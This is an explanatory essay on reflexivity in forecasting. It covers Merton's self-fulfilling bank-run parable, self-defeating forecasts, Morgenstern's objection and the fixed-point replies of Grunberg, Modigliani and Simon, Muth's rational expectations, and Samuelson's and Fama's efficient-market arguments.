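# Reflexivity and forecasting: how predictions change the social and financial outcomes they describe

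## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

In the social sciences, reflexivity is two-way causation between what people believe about a situation and the situation itself. It matters to forecasting because people can act on forecasts about themselves, and their actions can affect whether a predicted bank failure, grain glut or election result occurs. Sociologists, economists, philosophers and investors have all written about the effect, often under different names, and they disagree about how much of social and economic life remains predictable.

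The usual starting point is a parable about an invented bank in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. In 1932 the Last National Bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent, meaning that it owes more than it owns. Workers from a steel plant and a mattress factory queue to withdraw their savings. Their queue alarms other depositors, and a longer one forms the next day. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, so the withdrawals cause the Last National to fail and make the false rumour true.

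Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. He defined it as a "false definition of the situation" that evokes new behaviour "which makes the originally false conception come true". He took the idea from an older sociologist, W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." (Some writers have credited that line to Thomas's collaborator and later wife, Dorothy Swaine Thomas, but the American Sociological Association's *William Isaac Thomas* finds the phrasing in work from before the two met.) Merton's claim is narrower than Thomas's, because many false beliefs have real consequences but only a few become true as a result.

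### Merton's main case, and a doubt about it

Merton told the story of the bank to explain racial discrimination. After the First World War, white trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, saying that Black workers broke strikes. Thousands of Black workers, jobless and shut out of the unions, then took work from employers whose staff were on strike because few other jobs were open to them. The exclusion had produced the strikebreaking that the unionists used to justify it. As evidence, Merton noted that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries where unions had since admitted Black members. He made the same argument about schooling. Mississippi, he reported, spent five times as much on the average white pupil as on the average Black pupil, and a politician from the state could then cite the scarcity of Black doctors as proof of inferiority.

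In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Michael Biggs (2011) doubts that the schooling case is a self-fulfilling prophecy. His test is whether the outcome would change if the belief changed and everything else stayed the same. White officials might not have paid for equal schools even if they had come to think Black children equally able. The belief may have been a pretext for hatred and fear, in which case it did little to cause the unequal schooling. The same doubt applies to the union case, though less strongly. The disappearance of Black strikebreakers is good evidence that exclusion caused strikebreaking, but weaker evidence that a sincere belief about strikebreaking caused the exclusion.

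To settle whether a false belief can bring about its own confirmation, researchers have to plant the belief themselves, and they have done so in schools. They pick pupils at random, tell the teacher that these pupils have unusual promise, and compare test scores at the end of the year. Across the experiments that used intelligence tests, Biggs reports, the favoured pupils finished about a third of a standard deviation ahead of the rest when the researchers misled the teacher at the start of the school year, which put 63 per cent of them above the midpoint of the comparison group. So a false belief can confirm itself, to a modest degree. How often this happens depends on how often people hold false beliefs. Studies of schools in Michigan found that teachers' expectations mostly matched pupils' earlier results, for Black and white pupils alike, although underrating a Black pupil did more damage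 than underrating a white one. Biggs adds that the findings might have been different in the 1950s.

### The steps in between

A forecast affects the outcome in four steps. The people concerned must know of the forecast, believe it, and act on that belief, and enough of them must act to move the outcome. If any step is missing, the process stops. The philosopher Yotam Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, reaches much the same list by drawing on one that the philosopher Roger Buck made in 1963.

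The first distinction is between public forecasts, which the people concerned know about, and private forecasts, which they do not. A central bank's printed inflation forecast is public, while a share price forecast that an analyst locks in a drawer is private. If the rumour about the Last National had stayed in one man's head, the bank would have opened as usual on Thursday.

Publishing a forecast also has no effect if nobody believes it. Harel makes this point against Buck, who had emphasized whether a forecast was private or public. People can read a forecast and dismiss it, and a theory that has been in print for years can start to influence them once they change their minds. But they don't need to be fully convinced. A depositor may think it unlikely that the bank is in trouble and still withdraw, because a needless trip to the bank takes an hour, while wrongly staying at home could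 mean losing everything. Biggs uses this asymmetry to explain why runs start so easily. It means that a small suspicion can be enough for a forecast to pass the second step.

Governments have found action the easiest step to block. After the United States introduced federal deposit insurance, depositors who expected their bank to fail could still leave their money in it, because the insurer would cover the loss. Merton reports that an average of 2,276 banks a year suspended operations in the four years around the crash of 1929, compared with 28 a year in the twelve years after the insurance began. Congress passed other banking laws at the same time, so insurance cannot explain the whole fall. Economic historians also think that few of the earlier failures were sound banks ruined by fear. More generally, Merton doubted that telling people the truth would do much to break such self-fulfilling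 circles, and he favored institutional changes that remove the reason to act.

The last step is that enough people must act on the forecast to change the outcome. One nervous depositor does not sink a bank, and one farmer who switches crops does not shift the price of wheat. A forecast can still affect an outcome without making it certain. The philosopher Matthew Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, imagines an election in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes among decided voters, while ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Jones can win only if all ten coins fall for him, which has about a one in a thousand chance of happening. An analyst with a faulty model then announces on television that Jones will win, and eighteen people who had not meant to vote turn out for the expected winner. Jones now leads by nine, and his chance of winning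 passes 99.9 per cent. The announcement did not guarantee his win, since all ten coins could still fall for Smith, but it would be odd to deny that it had an effect.

In the wider sense of the term, a self-fulfilling forecast is one that becomes true, or truer, because people act on it. This drops Merton's requirement that the belief start out completely false and end up completely true. Biggs would keep the term narrower in another respect, reserving it for cases where at least some participants wrongly think that their belief merely reflected the facts. His definition excludes driving on the left in Britain. Drivers there keep left because they expect others to, and the expectation sustains itself, but no driver is mistaken about why.

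### Forecasts that defeat themselves

The same four steps can move an outcome away from the forecast. Suppose a radio station warns of an hour's delay on a bridge on the Friday before a holiday. Listeners believe the warning, and many leave on Saturday or take the train, so the bridge is nearly empty on Friday. The forecast was sound and would have come true if the station had not broadcast it. A self-defeating forecast becomes false, or less accurate, because people act on it. Merton called this type the "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote but did not pursue it.

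Harel uses Buck's example of a wheat price forecast. An agricultural economist predicts a glut and a sharp fall in price. So many growers believe the economist and use their land for something else that the glut never comes, and the price may even rise a little. Anyone who judged the economist by the price alone would conclude that the analysis had been bad.

Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the outcome that follows when P is published. The response function R combines the four steps: how many people hear the forecast, how far they trust it, what they do, and how much their actions affect the outcome. In the bridge example, suppose the delay is 60 minutes when the station announces none, and each announced minute keeps enough drivers away to cut the real delay by half a minute. Then R(P) = 60 − P/2, so an announcement of 60 minutes yields a delay of 30.

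Feedback is negative when R slopes down, so that a higher forecast lowers the outcome, as on the bridge. It is positive when R slopes up, as when a newspaper's forecast of heavy withdrawals from a bank leads more depositors to withdraw. Suppose depositors take out 2 per cent of their money on an ordinary day, but a published forecast of 50 per cent leads them to take out 45 per cent. The forecast would have been wrong by 48 points if it had stayed private. Publishing it reduces the error to 5 points, but withdrawals of either 45 or 50 per cent would ruin the bank.

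Positive feedback tends to go with self-fulfilling forecasts and negative feedback with self-defeating ones, but the match is loose. Suppose that the paper had forecast withdrawals of 10 per cent, and that this milder warning had been enough to bring out 40. The feedback is still positive, since the warning raised withdrawals, and yet the forecast has ended up further from the truth than if the editor had spiked it. What becomes of a particular forecast depends on the number published as well as on the slope. (A forecast that equals the outcome it produces, so that R(P) = P, is a fixed point; whether one always exists is a mathematical question with a history of its own.)

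### Oracles, comets and rain

The philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In the Greek story, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father and marry his mother, and the efforts to escape the prophecy bring it about. Popper's term covers influence both towards the forecast and away from it. The effect was awkward for him because he also held that the natural and social sciences share one method. *Popper and the Oedipus effect* argues that he never removed the inconsistency.

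Merton thought that predictions could change what they predict only in human affairs. Astronomers' predictions of the return of Halley's comet, for example, do not alter its orbit. Similarly, a forecast of rain changes how many people carry umbrellas but does not affect the rain. A weather forecaster can therefore compare forecasts with outcomes without wondering whether the forecasts influenced the results.

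Forecasts about nature can also change their outcomes if the people who believe them can affect what happens, so Merton's line between nature and human affairs is not quite right. A rain forecast doesn't change the rain, though it does change how many people carry umbrellas. But a forecast that an asteroid was about to strike the Earth would change the asteroid's path if it led engineers to find a way to deflect it. That example is Harel's, and he also gives a real one. Decades ago many zoologists expected the snow leopard to die out soon. Governments and conservation groups acted on the warning, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature stopped listing the species as endangered. Harel counts this as a forecast that defeated itself, which is right if the conservation work made the difference and the early estimates were not simply too pessimistic.

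Philosophers have also argued over whether a forecast can change its outcome without involving people. Adolf Grünbaum described a computer that predicts that a missile will miss, sends the missile new instructions, and so makes its own prediction false. Buck replied that the missile follows instructions and holds no beliefs. The dispute was mostly about definitions, as Buck himself came to think. Harel argues that the effect requires agents who act on beliefs, and that humans are so far the only ones known.

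### Why success proves so little

Merton also noted that the man who spread the rumour about the Last National can cite its closure as proof that he was right all along. Merton called this a "reign of error". Onlookers could reasonably make the mistake of believing the man, because most banks that people expect to fail really are in trouble, and the closure alone does not show whether the bank was already in trouble or failed because of the rumour.

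Kopec puts the point in terms of probability. Suppose an economist's worthless theory implies that Smith's bank will collapse. The economist publishes the prediction, the customers run, and the bank collapses. Whether the collapse supports the theory depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the collapse if the theory is true divided by its probability if the theory is false. A ratio above one supports the theory, a ratio below one counts against it, and a ratio of one means the collapse is not evidence either way. Publication was enough by itself to bring the bank down, so the collapse was certain whether the theory was true or false. The ratio is therefore one, and the successful prediction is not evidence for the theory.

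Where publication only shifts the odds, the result is less tidy. Kopec supposes three voters, A, B and C, who choose between candidates X and Y by tossing coins. An analyst has the hypothesis that A will vote for X, and on that basis forecasts that X will win. If nobody hears the forecast, X wins with probability 3/4 when the hypothesis is true (B and C would both have to go the other way) and 1/4 when it is false. The ratio is 3, so a win for X is fair evidence for the hypothesis. Now let the voters hear the forecast, and let it persuade B to vote for X outright. X is certain to win if A votes for X, and has an even chance if A does not. The ratio falls to 2. Kopec varies the voters' response in two further ways, and the ratio moves in both directions:

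| What the forecast does | Chance that X wins if the hypothesis is true | Chance that X wins if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody hears it | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 |
| It wins over B | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| It makes X certain to win if the hypothesis is false | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| It makes X certain to win if the hypothesis is true | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |

In the third row, a correct forecast is evidence against the reasoning that led to it. These are toy cases, as Kopec says, and nobody has shown how common their real counterparts are. But they rule out a simple correction, such as marking down every successful public forecast by a fixed amount, because the size and even the direction of the adjustment depend on how people respond. A failed forecast can be misleading too, since the empty bridge is no evidence against the radio station's traffic model.

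Harel suggests comparing how accurate a theory's forecasts were before and after the people concerned came to believe them, a check that uses only observable facts. A theory that forecast wheat prices well while it was unpublished, and badly once growers had read it, has probably defeated itself, whereas one that did badly in both periods was probably just wrong. The comparison assumes that nothing else important changed between the two periods, but in a market something usually has. It also requires a record of private forecasts, which a forecaster who published from the start will not have.

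## Can a published forecast be correct? Morgenstern's objection and the fixed-point reply

A radio station that knows how its listeners react could try to allow for their reaction. In the bridge example, an announced delay of 60 minutes keeps so many drivers away that the real delay is 30. If the station announces 30 instead, fewer drivers stay away and the real delay is 45. Announcing 45 produces a delay of 37.5, and announcing 37.5 produces one of 41.25. Each correction changes what the drivers do, so the station has to correct its forecast again.

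The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern (1928), in *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting"), concluded from this kind of regress that economic forecasting was impossible in principle. He wrote the book during a stay at Harvard, where the Harvard Economic Service was forecasting business conditions from regular patterns in its "ABC curves". The historian Robert Leonard (2010), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, finds several arguments in the book, not all of them consistent. Morgenstern thought that economic data were too few and too mixed for statistical inference, and that the mechanisms underneath prices followed only loose laws. Better data and theory might one day answer those objections. But he also argued that consumers would react to a forecast in ways that made it false, whereas an astronomer's prediction does not affect the stars. This argument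 applies even to a forecaster with perfect data and theory.

Morgenstern wrote that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Walter Friedman's *Fortune Tellers*, 2014). He compared the forecaster's position to the contest between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty. Holmes is on a train to Dover that stops at Canterbury, and Moriarty is following him. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go on to Dover, Holmes should get off at Canterbury, but Moriarty can work that out too, so Holmes should stay on the train, and so on without end. Morgenstern thought that adding more people makes the problem worse, and an economy contains millions. A forecaster could avoid the problem by keeping the forecast private, but then it would be no use to the businesses that wanted it.

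### The reply of 1954

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied that a forecaster can normally find at least one number that comes true after publication. To isolate the effect of publication, they assumed that a correct private forecast was possible. They argued that anyone who can forecast a price privately must already know how people form expectations and act on them, and can therefore work out how people would respond to a published number. In the notation of the previous section, the forecaster knows the response function R, and the only remaining question is whether some P satisfies R(P) = P.

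For the bridge, the equation P = 60 − P/2 has the solution P = 40. If the station announces a 40-minute delay, just enough drivers stay at home to make the delay 40 minutes.

The general proof for one variable needs two conditions. The outcome must have a lowest and a highest possible value, as a share of the vote lies between 0 and 100 per cent. R must also be continuous, which means roughly that a small change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome. A graph of R has the published forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from the lowest value, k, to the highest, K. Forecast and outcome are equal along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. At the left edge the forecast is k and the outcome cannot be lower, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge the forecast is K and the outcome cannot be higher, so the curve ends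 on or below it. Because the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal, and where it does, R(P) = P. In symbols, R(P) − P is zero or more at k and zero or less at K, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals zero somewhere from k to K. In *Performative Prediction*, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner (2023) illustrate this by inviting the reader to try joining the two edges with a pencil without lifting it or touching the diagonal.

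The fixed-point argument fails without the bounds. Suppose traders always pay one dollar more than the published price forecast. Then a forecast of P leads to a price of R(P) = P + 1. This function is continuous, but every forecast is a dollar too low.

A forecaster often has to publish several numbers at once, such as the prices of wheat and steel and the level of wages, each of which affects the others. Grunberg and Modigliani covered this case with a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. The theorem applies to a set of points that is bounded, includes its own edges and has no holes or dents. Any continuous function that sends every point of such a set to a point in the same set sends at least one point to itself. If each point is a list of forecasts, and the function gives the outcomes that follow when that list is published, then under these conditions at least one list would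 come true.

A correct forecast can exist even if repeated corrections never reach it. Roger Buck argued in 1963 that the theorem was about the series of corrections, and that if the series settles down, the forecaster eventually catches up with the public. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that this was a tempting mistake. On the bridge the corrections do settle down, since 60, 30, 45, 37.5 and 41.25 approach 40. But suppose that the drivers are more easily scared, and each announced minute cuts the delay by two minutes until the queue vanishes. An announcement of 60 then empties the bridge, and an announcement of 0 fills it with a 60-minute queue, so a station that corrects itself each week will swing between the two forever. An announcement of 20 would still be right, and the station can find it without trial and error by solving the equation once.

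So a forecaster who proceeds by trial and error cannot escape the regress, but one who knows R can avoid it. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of forecasting social events already arise in private forecasting, and Buck agreed that publication adds no special problem.

### Simon's election

In the same year Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist, used the same mathematics to ask whether a pollster can publish a correct election forecast. The forecast might move voters toward the candidate who is ahead (a bandwagon effect) or the one who is behind (an underdog effect).

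Suppose that a candidate would win 48 per cent of the vote if nobody published a poll, and that some voters like to back a winner. For every point by which the published share, P, falls short of 50 per cent, the candidate loses 0.4 of a point. The candidate's actual share is then R(P) = 0.48 + 0.4(P − 0.5). If a pollster publishes 48 per cent, the candidate gets 47.2 per cent. A correct public forecast must equal the result that follows its publication, so P = 0.48 + 0.4(P − 0.5), which gives 0.6P = 0.28 and P ≈ 46.7 per cent.

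With a sympathy vote, the 0.4 becomes minus 0.4, and the fixed point moves to 48.6 per cent. The table shows the result of publishing various figures in each case.

| Published share | Result with a bandwagon | Result with a sympathy vote |
|---|---|---|
| 46.7% | 46.7% | 49.3% |
| 48% | 47.2% | 48.8% |
| 48.6% | 47.4% | 48.6% |
| 50% | 48% | 48% |
| 56% | 50.4% | 45.6% |

A public forecast can be correct and still change the result. Publishing 46.7 per cent lowers the candidate's share by 1.3 points, a loss that would not have happened without the poll. In the bottom row, a poll that is eight points too high turns a loser into a winner if there is a bandwagon effect, so the pollster names the right winner but gets the share badly wrong. Researchers have tried to measure how large such effects are in real elections.

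### When the curve jumps

The proof is sound, so critics have challenged its conditions. Harel collects the objections to the continuity condition. Simon's proof requires a vote share to be a continuous variable, and the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert pointed out in 1982 that it is not. In a town with ten voters and two candidates, a candidate can get 40 or 50 per cent but not 46.7. Audun Øfsti and Dag Østerberg added in the same year that newspapers round their polls, and that readers round the figures themselves when the newspapers don't.

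Both points are correct, and Simon's case shows how much they matter. Suppose that newspapers print only whole percentages. In the bandwagon case, a printed 47 yields 46.8, which rounds to 47, so the forecast comes true. A printed 46 also comes true, since it yields 46.4. In the sympathy case, a printed 48 yields 48.8, which rounds to 49, and a printed 49 yields 48.4, which rounds to 48. No whole number is correct. But both forecasts miss by less than a point, and a newspaper that printed one decimal place could publish 48.6 and be correct. In an electorate of millions, the gap between one possible vote share and the next is tiny. Aubert's objection therefore defeats the claim that an exactly correct forecast must exist, but it is a much weaker objection to the claim that a nearly correct one does.

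Large jumps cause larger forecast errors. The sociologist Richard Henshel noted in 1995 that shops charge $39.99 because many customers balk at $40. Suppose that a published price forecast of $40 or more puts off so many buyers that the price ends up at $38, while any lower forecast leads them to buy and the price reaches $41. The curve then jumps over the diagonal at $40 without touching it, so every possible forecast is wrong by at least a dollar. But this requires buyers to react at the same figure. If some balk at $39, others at $40 and others at $42, their combined response is a steep slope with no large break, and the curve crosses the diagonal again.

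The chase to Dover is a harder case, because Holmes wants any forecast of his movements to be wrong. Harel calls a reaction "vicious" when people set out to falsify the prediction, and he thinks a correct public forecast is impossible in such cases. If Holmes reads that he will get off at Dover, he gets off at Canterbury, and if he reads Canterbury, he stays on until Dover. Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann later resolved the chase in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) by having each man choose his station at random, with odds set so that neither can do better by changing his own. Publishing those odds gives neither man a reason to act differently, so the forecast can be correct.

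People can also react in ways that nobody foresaw. Harel, following the economist Bruno Frey, argues that a creative response is by definition unpredictable, since anyone who could predict it would already have thought of it. His example is again the asteroid that engineers learn to deflect. R is then unknown to everyone, including the people whose behaviour it describes. Harel admits that this is a problem for private forecasts too, because people are just as creative when they have not read a forecast, though a forecast of disaster may bring out more inventiveness than usual.

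### Several right answers, or none that anyone can find

The theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be more. The bank in the previous section had withdrawals of 2 per cent on an ordinary day, and a published forecast of 2 per cent alarms nobody and comes true. A forecast of 10 per cent led to withdrawals of 40 per cent, and a forecast of 50 per cent led to 45, so the curve of R must cross the diagonal between those two forecasts. If withdrawals rise evenly between them, it crosses at about 44 per cent. If the curve has no breaks, there is also a crossing somewhere between 2 and 10 per cent. A newspaper could therefore be right by publishing either 2 or 44 per cent, but in the second case the bank would fail. The theorem gives no reason to choose one over the other, and both would be accurate, so the editor's choice determines what happens to the bank.

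Even if there is only one fixed point, the forecaster has to find it. Alfonso Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses how much the forecaster must know to do so. The correct forecast depends on how far people will believe it, so it differs with each degree of trust. Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that the forecaster knows the degree of trust along with everything else in R. If the forecaster doesn't, a correct forecast may exist that nobody can identify.

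Simon's election gives an idea of the cost. Say the pollster thinks that the bandwagon effect is 0.4 and publishes 46.7 per cent, but voters trust the poll only half as much as expected and the effect is 0.2. The candidate gets 47.3, and the forecast is wrong by about 0.7 of a point. Had the pollster ignored the effect and published 48, the candidate would have got 47.6 and the error would have been 0.4. A correction based on a bad estimate of the response can be worse than no correction. (Computer scientists have since devised algorithms that look for a fixed point by repeated trial, without a full model of R.)

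Small forecasting errors can also have lasting effects. Palacio-Vera reports a 1964 result by the economist Kurt Rothschild about a crop whose growers decide what to plant before they know the price. If the market is stable and the published forecast is perfect, the price swings less and less until it settles at equilibrium, where supply matches demand. If the forecast is imperfect, the price never reaches equilibrium, whether the growers believe the forecast fully or only in part. Henshel went further in criticizing Grunberg and Modigliani, suggesting that their theorem might be logically faultless and yet apply to no real case.

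J. S. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) uses a model of a whole economy in which people trade under uncertainty, and asks whether any public forecast would be statistically correct if the traders believed it. A statistically correct forecast gets the odds right, though not every single outcome. Jordan found that such a forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. This problem doesn't depend on odd prices, rounding or spiteful opponents. It weakens Grunberg and Modigliani's claim that correct public forecasting is normally possible, because a forecaster may have to leave out useful information to have a chance of being correct. But the result shows what can happen in a model, not how many actual economies have the problem.

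### Contrarians and followers

In Palacio-Vera's own model, whether a published forecast can be correct depends on who reads it. Each person chooses between two actions and expects some share of the others to choose each one. Contrarians, whom he calls "hermits", do the opposite of what they expect most people to do, like drivers choosing the emptier of two roads. Followers, whom he calls "trackers", do what they expect most people to do, like depositors in a bank run. After each round, people compare their expectation with what happened and revise it by some fraction of the error.

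Suppose that drivers choosing between two equally good roads, A and B, are all contrarians. They expect 70 per cent of the traffic on A, so only 30 per cent take it. If they correct their whole error, they expect 30 per cent the next day, 70 per cent take A, and the traffic alternates for ever. If they correct three quarters of the error, their expectations run 70, 40, 55 and 47.5 per cent, and the traffic approaches an even split. In the second case a forecast of an even split eventually comes true, even if drivers only half believe it at first and the forecaster does not know how they form their expectations. The same is true of a mixture of contrarians and followers, and the traffic evens out fastest when the two groups are equal in size, because their reactions cancel.

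In a population made up only of followers, by contrast, any shared expectation confirms itself, so there is a continuum of possible outcomes and a private forecaster cannot tell which will occur. A public forecaster whom everyone believes can be right by naming one of them. If people only partly believe the forecaster, the public forecast fails, though a forecaster who knows the degree of trust can still be right in private. In Palacio-Vera's example, a forecaster announces that seven eighths of people will cooperate, knows that only half that share will, and privately predicts seven sixteenths.

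On this account, forecasters mostly need to get the private forecast right when their audience includes many contrarians, as Grunberg and Modigliani said, and mostly need to be believed when it consists of followers. The distinction is useful, but the favorable result for contrarians is limited. The forecast becomes correct only after several rounds of adjustment, whereas Grunberg and Modigliani wanted one that was right the first time. The outcome must also be the only one the crowd could settle on, and the crowd must reach it before circumstances change it. The model assumes linear responses and no tipping points, and Palacio-Vera does not test it on data.

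### Muth puts the fixed point inside the economy

Grunberg and Modigliani had imagined a forecaster outside the market who publishes a number to the people in it. The American economist John Muth, in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961), treated the people in the market as the forecasters. He proposed that firms' expectations are "essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory". He called such expectations rational, but warned that he was describing what firms do, not what they ought to do.

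His main example is a crop that growers must plant a season ahead and cannot store. Measure the price as its distance above or below the normal level. Buyers take less when the price is high, and growers plant more when they expect it to be high. Let β be the strength of the buyers' response to the price and γ the strength of the growers' response to the price they expect. Setting the amount bought equal to the amount grown, and letting good and bad weather average out, gives

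average price = −(γ/β) × expected price.

This is a response function with negative feedback, like the one for the bridge. If γ is half of β and growers expect a price 10 cents above normal, they plant so much that the price averages 5 cents below normal. The only expectation that is right on average is a deviation of zero, meaning the normal price. Muth's hypothesis is that growers' average expectation equals this fixed point.

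The rival account at the time was the cobweb theory, in which growers expect last year's price to continue. With the same numbers and steady weather, a price 10 cents above normal is followed by one 5 cents below, then 2.5 above, and so on. The growers expect a price on the wrong side of normal every year and never notice. Muth thought this implausible because anyone who could forecast better than the growers could profit by going into the business, holding stocks of goods that keep, or selling forecasts to the growers. The opportunity would vanish only when the growers' average expectation matched the theory's prediction. He also had some evidence from studies of farm prices, in which farmers' average expectations were more accurate than simple extrapolation, although individual farmers differed widely. A graph of cattle prices that an earlier economist had offered in support of the cobweb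 theory fitted it only if cattle took five to seven years to produce.

If Muth is right, Morgenstern's problem largely disappears. Muth argued that a public forecast, in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense, would have no substantial effect on the economy unless it drew on inside information. People who already expect the fixed point have no reason to change their plans when a forecast of it is published.

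Muth's approach requires a much stronger assumption about knowledge. Grunberg and Modigliani needed one forecaster who knew R, while Muth needs a whole industry to behave, on average, as if it knew R, though he did not suppose that business owners solve equations. The essay *Hayek and Rational Expectations* (2017) defends the modest claim that a model should be consistent when the people in it expect what it predicts. A model that fails this test contradicts itself. It is a further claim about the world that actual growers, investors or voters expect what the best model predicts, and a model can be consistent even if that claim is false.

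Muth's claim about the world rests partly on his argument that individual firms' errors have a negligible effect overall as long as they are not strongly correlated with one another. If a hundred growers each independently misjudge the price by 10 cents, some too high and some too low, their average will typically be off by about 1 cent. But if they all read the same mistaken newsletter and expect 10 cents too much, the average is off by the full 10 cents, they overplant, and the price falls 5 cents below normal. A forecast with wide reach and authority, the kind that worried Morgenstern, can give thousands of people the same error. Muth showed how economists could adapt his model to some shared biases, such as giving too much weight to recent news, but left open whether such biases matter much in practice.

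## The efficient-market view: known patterns are traded away

Muth argued that anyone who could forecast crop prices better than the growers could profit until the advantage was gone. The argument is stronger for shares, because traders can buy them in seconds instead of waiting for the next planting season. Suppose a share trades at $100 and everyone learns that it will be worth $110 in a week. Holders will not sell for much less than $110, and buyers will bid the price up until it leaves only the return they require for holding the share for a week. If that return is 0.2 per cent, the price rises at once to 110/1.002, or about $109.78. Almost all of the rise happens within minutes, so a researcher who later studies prices over the rest of the week will find almost no increase.

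The price forecast was right, since the share was worth $110 a week later. But it was self-defeating as a trading rule, because anyone who read it and bought the share to gain 10 per cent got only 0.2 per cent. Let P be the return that a sound public forecast implies, measured from the old price, and R(P) the return to people who buy after the news is out. R(P) is 0.2 per cent whether P is 10 per cent or 50, so the only forecast of the return that comes true is 0.2 per cent. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) gives a more general fixed-point version of this argument, in which the only forecastable returns that remain after trading are those that compensate investors for bearing risk.

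The efficient market hypothesis holds that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can use that information to earn abnormal returns. As in a bank run, a forecast changes the outcome only if enough people act on it. If a single trader with $5,000 learns that a $100 share will rise to $110, her purchases barely affect the price and she earns close to 10 per cent. A forecast can therefore make money for as long as it stays private. Trading costs also allow small patterns to persist. If buying and selling a share costs $1 in all, buyers stop at about $109, and the last dollar of the rise remains forecastable because nobody can profit from it.

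### Samuelson's theorem

The economist Paul Samuelson (1965, reprinted 2015) turned the idea into a theorem in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*. The historian Thomas Delcey (2019) sets out its steps in *Samuelson vs Fama on the Efficient Market Hypothesis*. Samuelson considered futures contracts, which fix a price today for a commodity to be delivered later. On the delivery date, the contract price must equal the ordinary market price, or traders could profit by buying at one and selling at the other. Samuelson assumed that before that date, competition sets the contract price at the expected value of the later market price, given what traders know.

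Suppose a bushel of wheat will be worth $6 after a dry summer and $4 after a wet one, and in July the two are equally likely. A futures contract for one bushel then costs $5. In August, a weather report will either raise the chance of a dry summer to 80 per cent, which moves the price to $5.60, or cut it to 20 per cent, which moves the price to $4.40. The two reports are equally likely, so the average August price is $5, the same as the July price. Traders in July know that the price will change, but they cannot predict the direction.

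Let S be the market price on delivery, Y the contract price and I the information traders have. Samuelson's assumption is that Y today equals E[S | I today], the expected value of S given today's information. The best estimate today of tomorrow's best estimate is simply today's estimate, so

E[Y tomorrow | I today] = Y today.

Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. The theorem places almost no restriction on the wheat price itself. If wheat is always cheap at harvest and expensive in spring, anyone can forecast the seasonal swing, but the contract for spring delivery already costs more than the contract for harvest delivery, so neither contract's price tends to drift. Samuelson then extended the result to prices that rise on average at a constant percentage rate.

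The theorem assumes that traders know the true odds. If they all wrongly think that a dry summer is 80 per cent likely, the contract costs $5.60 in July and will lose 60 cents on average. Samuelson wrote that his result "does not prove that actual competitive markets work well". He also denied that random-looking numbers are a sign of competition. A monopolist who sells at a fixed price to many independent customers may see sales fluctuate randomly too.

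### Fama's definition

Eugene Fama, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the hypothesis its best-known form. A market is efficient, wrote Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. He conceded that this was too general to test, so he restated it in terms of expected returns. If Φ is the set of information in question, the condition is

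E[return over the next period | Φ] = required return,

where the required return is what investors demand for waiting and for bearing the share's risk. A share with a required return of 8 per cent a year and no dividend can trade at $100 while everyone expects it to cost $108 next year. The forecast of a rise is public, yet nobody bids the price up, because investors want that 8 per cent before they will hold the share. The hypothesis excludes any trading system that uses only the information in Φ and earns more than the required return on average.

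Fama distinguished three forms of the hypothesis by what Φ contains. In the weak form, Φ contains only past prices, so a trader cannot gain by studying price charts. In the semi-strong form, it contains all public information, including company accounts and news. The strong form adds private information. If a company's directors know that its shares will be worth $110 but have not announced why, a price of $100 is consistent with the semi-strong form but not with the strong form, under which even the directors could not profit from what they know.

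Fama found strong support for the weak form in the thirty shares of the Dow Jones index. The correlation between one day's price change and the next never exceeded about 0.12 in either direction. With so many days of data, even a correlation of 0.06 was statistically significant, but it accounted for only 0.36 per cent of the variation in price changes. He also reviewed tests of "filter" rules. A trader who uses a 1 per cent filter buys when the price has risen 1 per cent from a low, then sells and bets on a fall when it has dropped 1 per cent from a high. Very small filters beat holding the shares before costs, but they required so many trades that even a floor trader's fee of about 0.1 per cent per purchase and sale cancelled the gain. Fama saw no important evidence against the semi-strong form and only limited evidence against the strong form, though he called the hypothesis extreme and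 did not expect it to be literally true.

### The joint-hypothesis problem

Testing whether traders have removed a profitable pattern means comparing its expected return with the return investors require, which nobody can observe. Suppose that shares with a low price relative to the company's assets earn 11 per cent a year while other shares earn 8. If investors require 8 per cent on both groups, traders have failed to remove a profitable pattern. If investors require 11 per cent on the cheap shares because such companies tend to fail in recessions, when people can least afford losses, the extra return is compensation for risk. We cannot tell from the returns alone which explanation is right.

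Every test of market efficiency also tests some model of required returns, so a failed test does not show which of the two is wrong. In an interview with Joseph Walker, *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, Fama said that nobody can claim that prices reflect all information "unless you take a stance on what the price should be". Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets: II*, concluded that efficiency "per se is not testable". By then economists had found that the forecastable part of returns was small from day to day but made up as much as 40 per cent of the variation in returns over two to ten years. Fama leaned towards explaining this by rational changes in required returns, but he accepted that the tests could not prove it. He still held to the efficient-market hypothesis after the crash of 2008.

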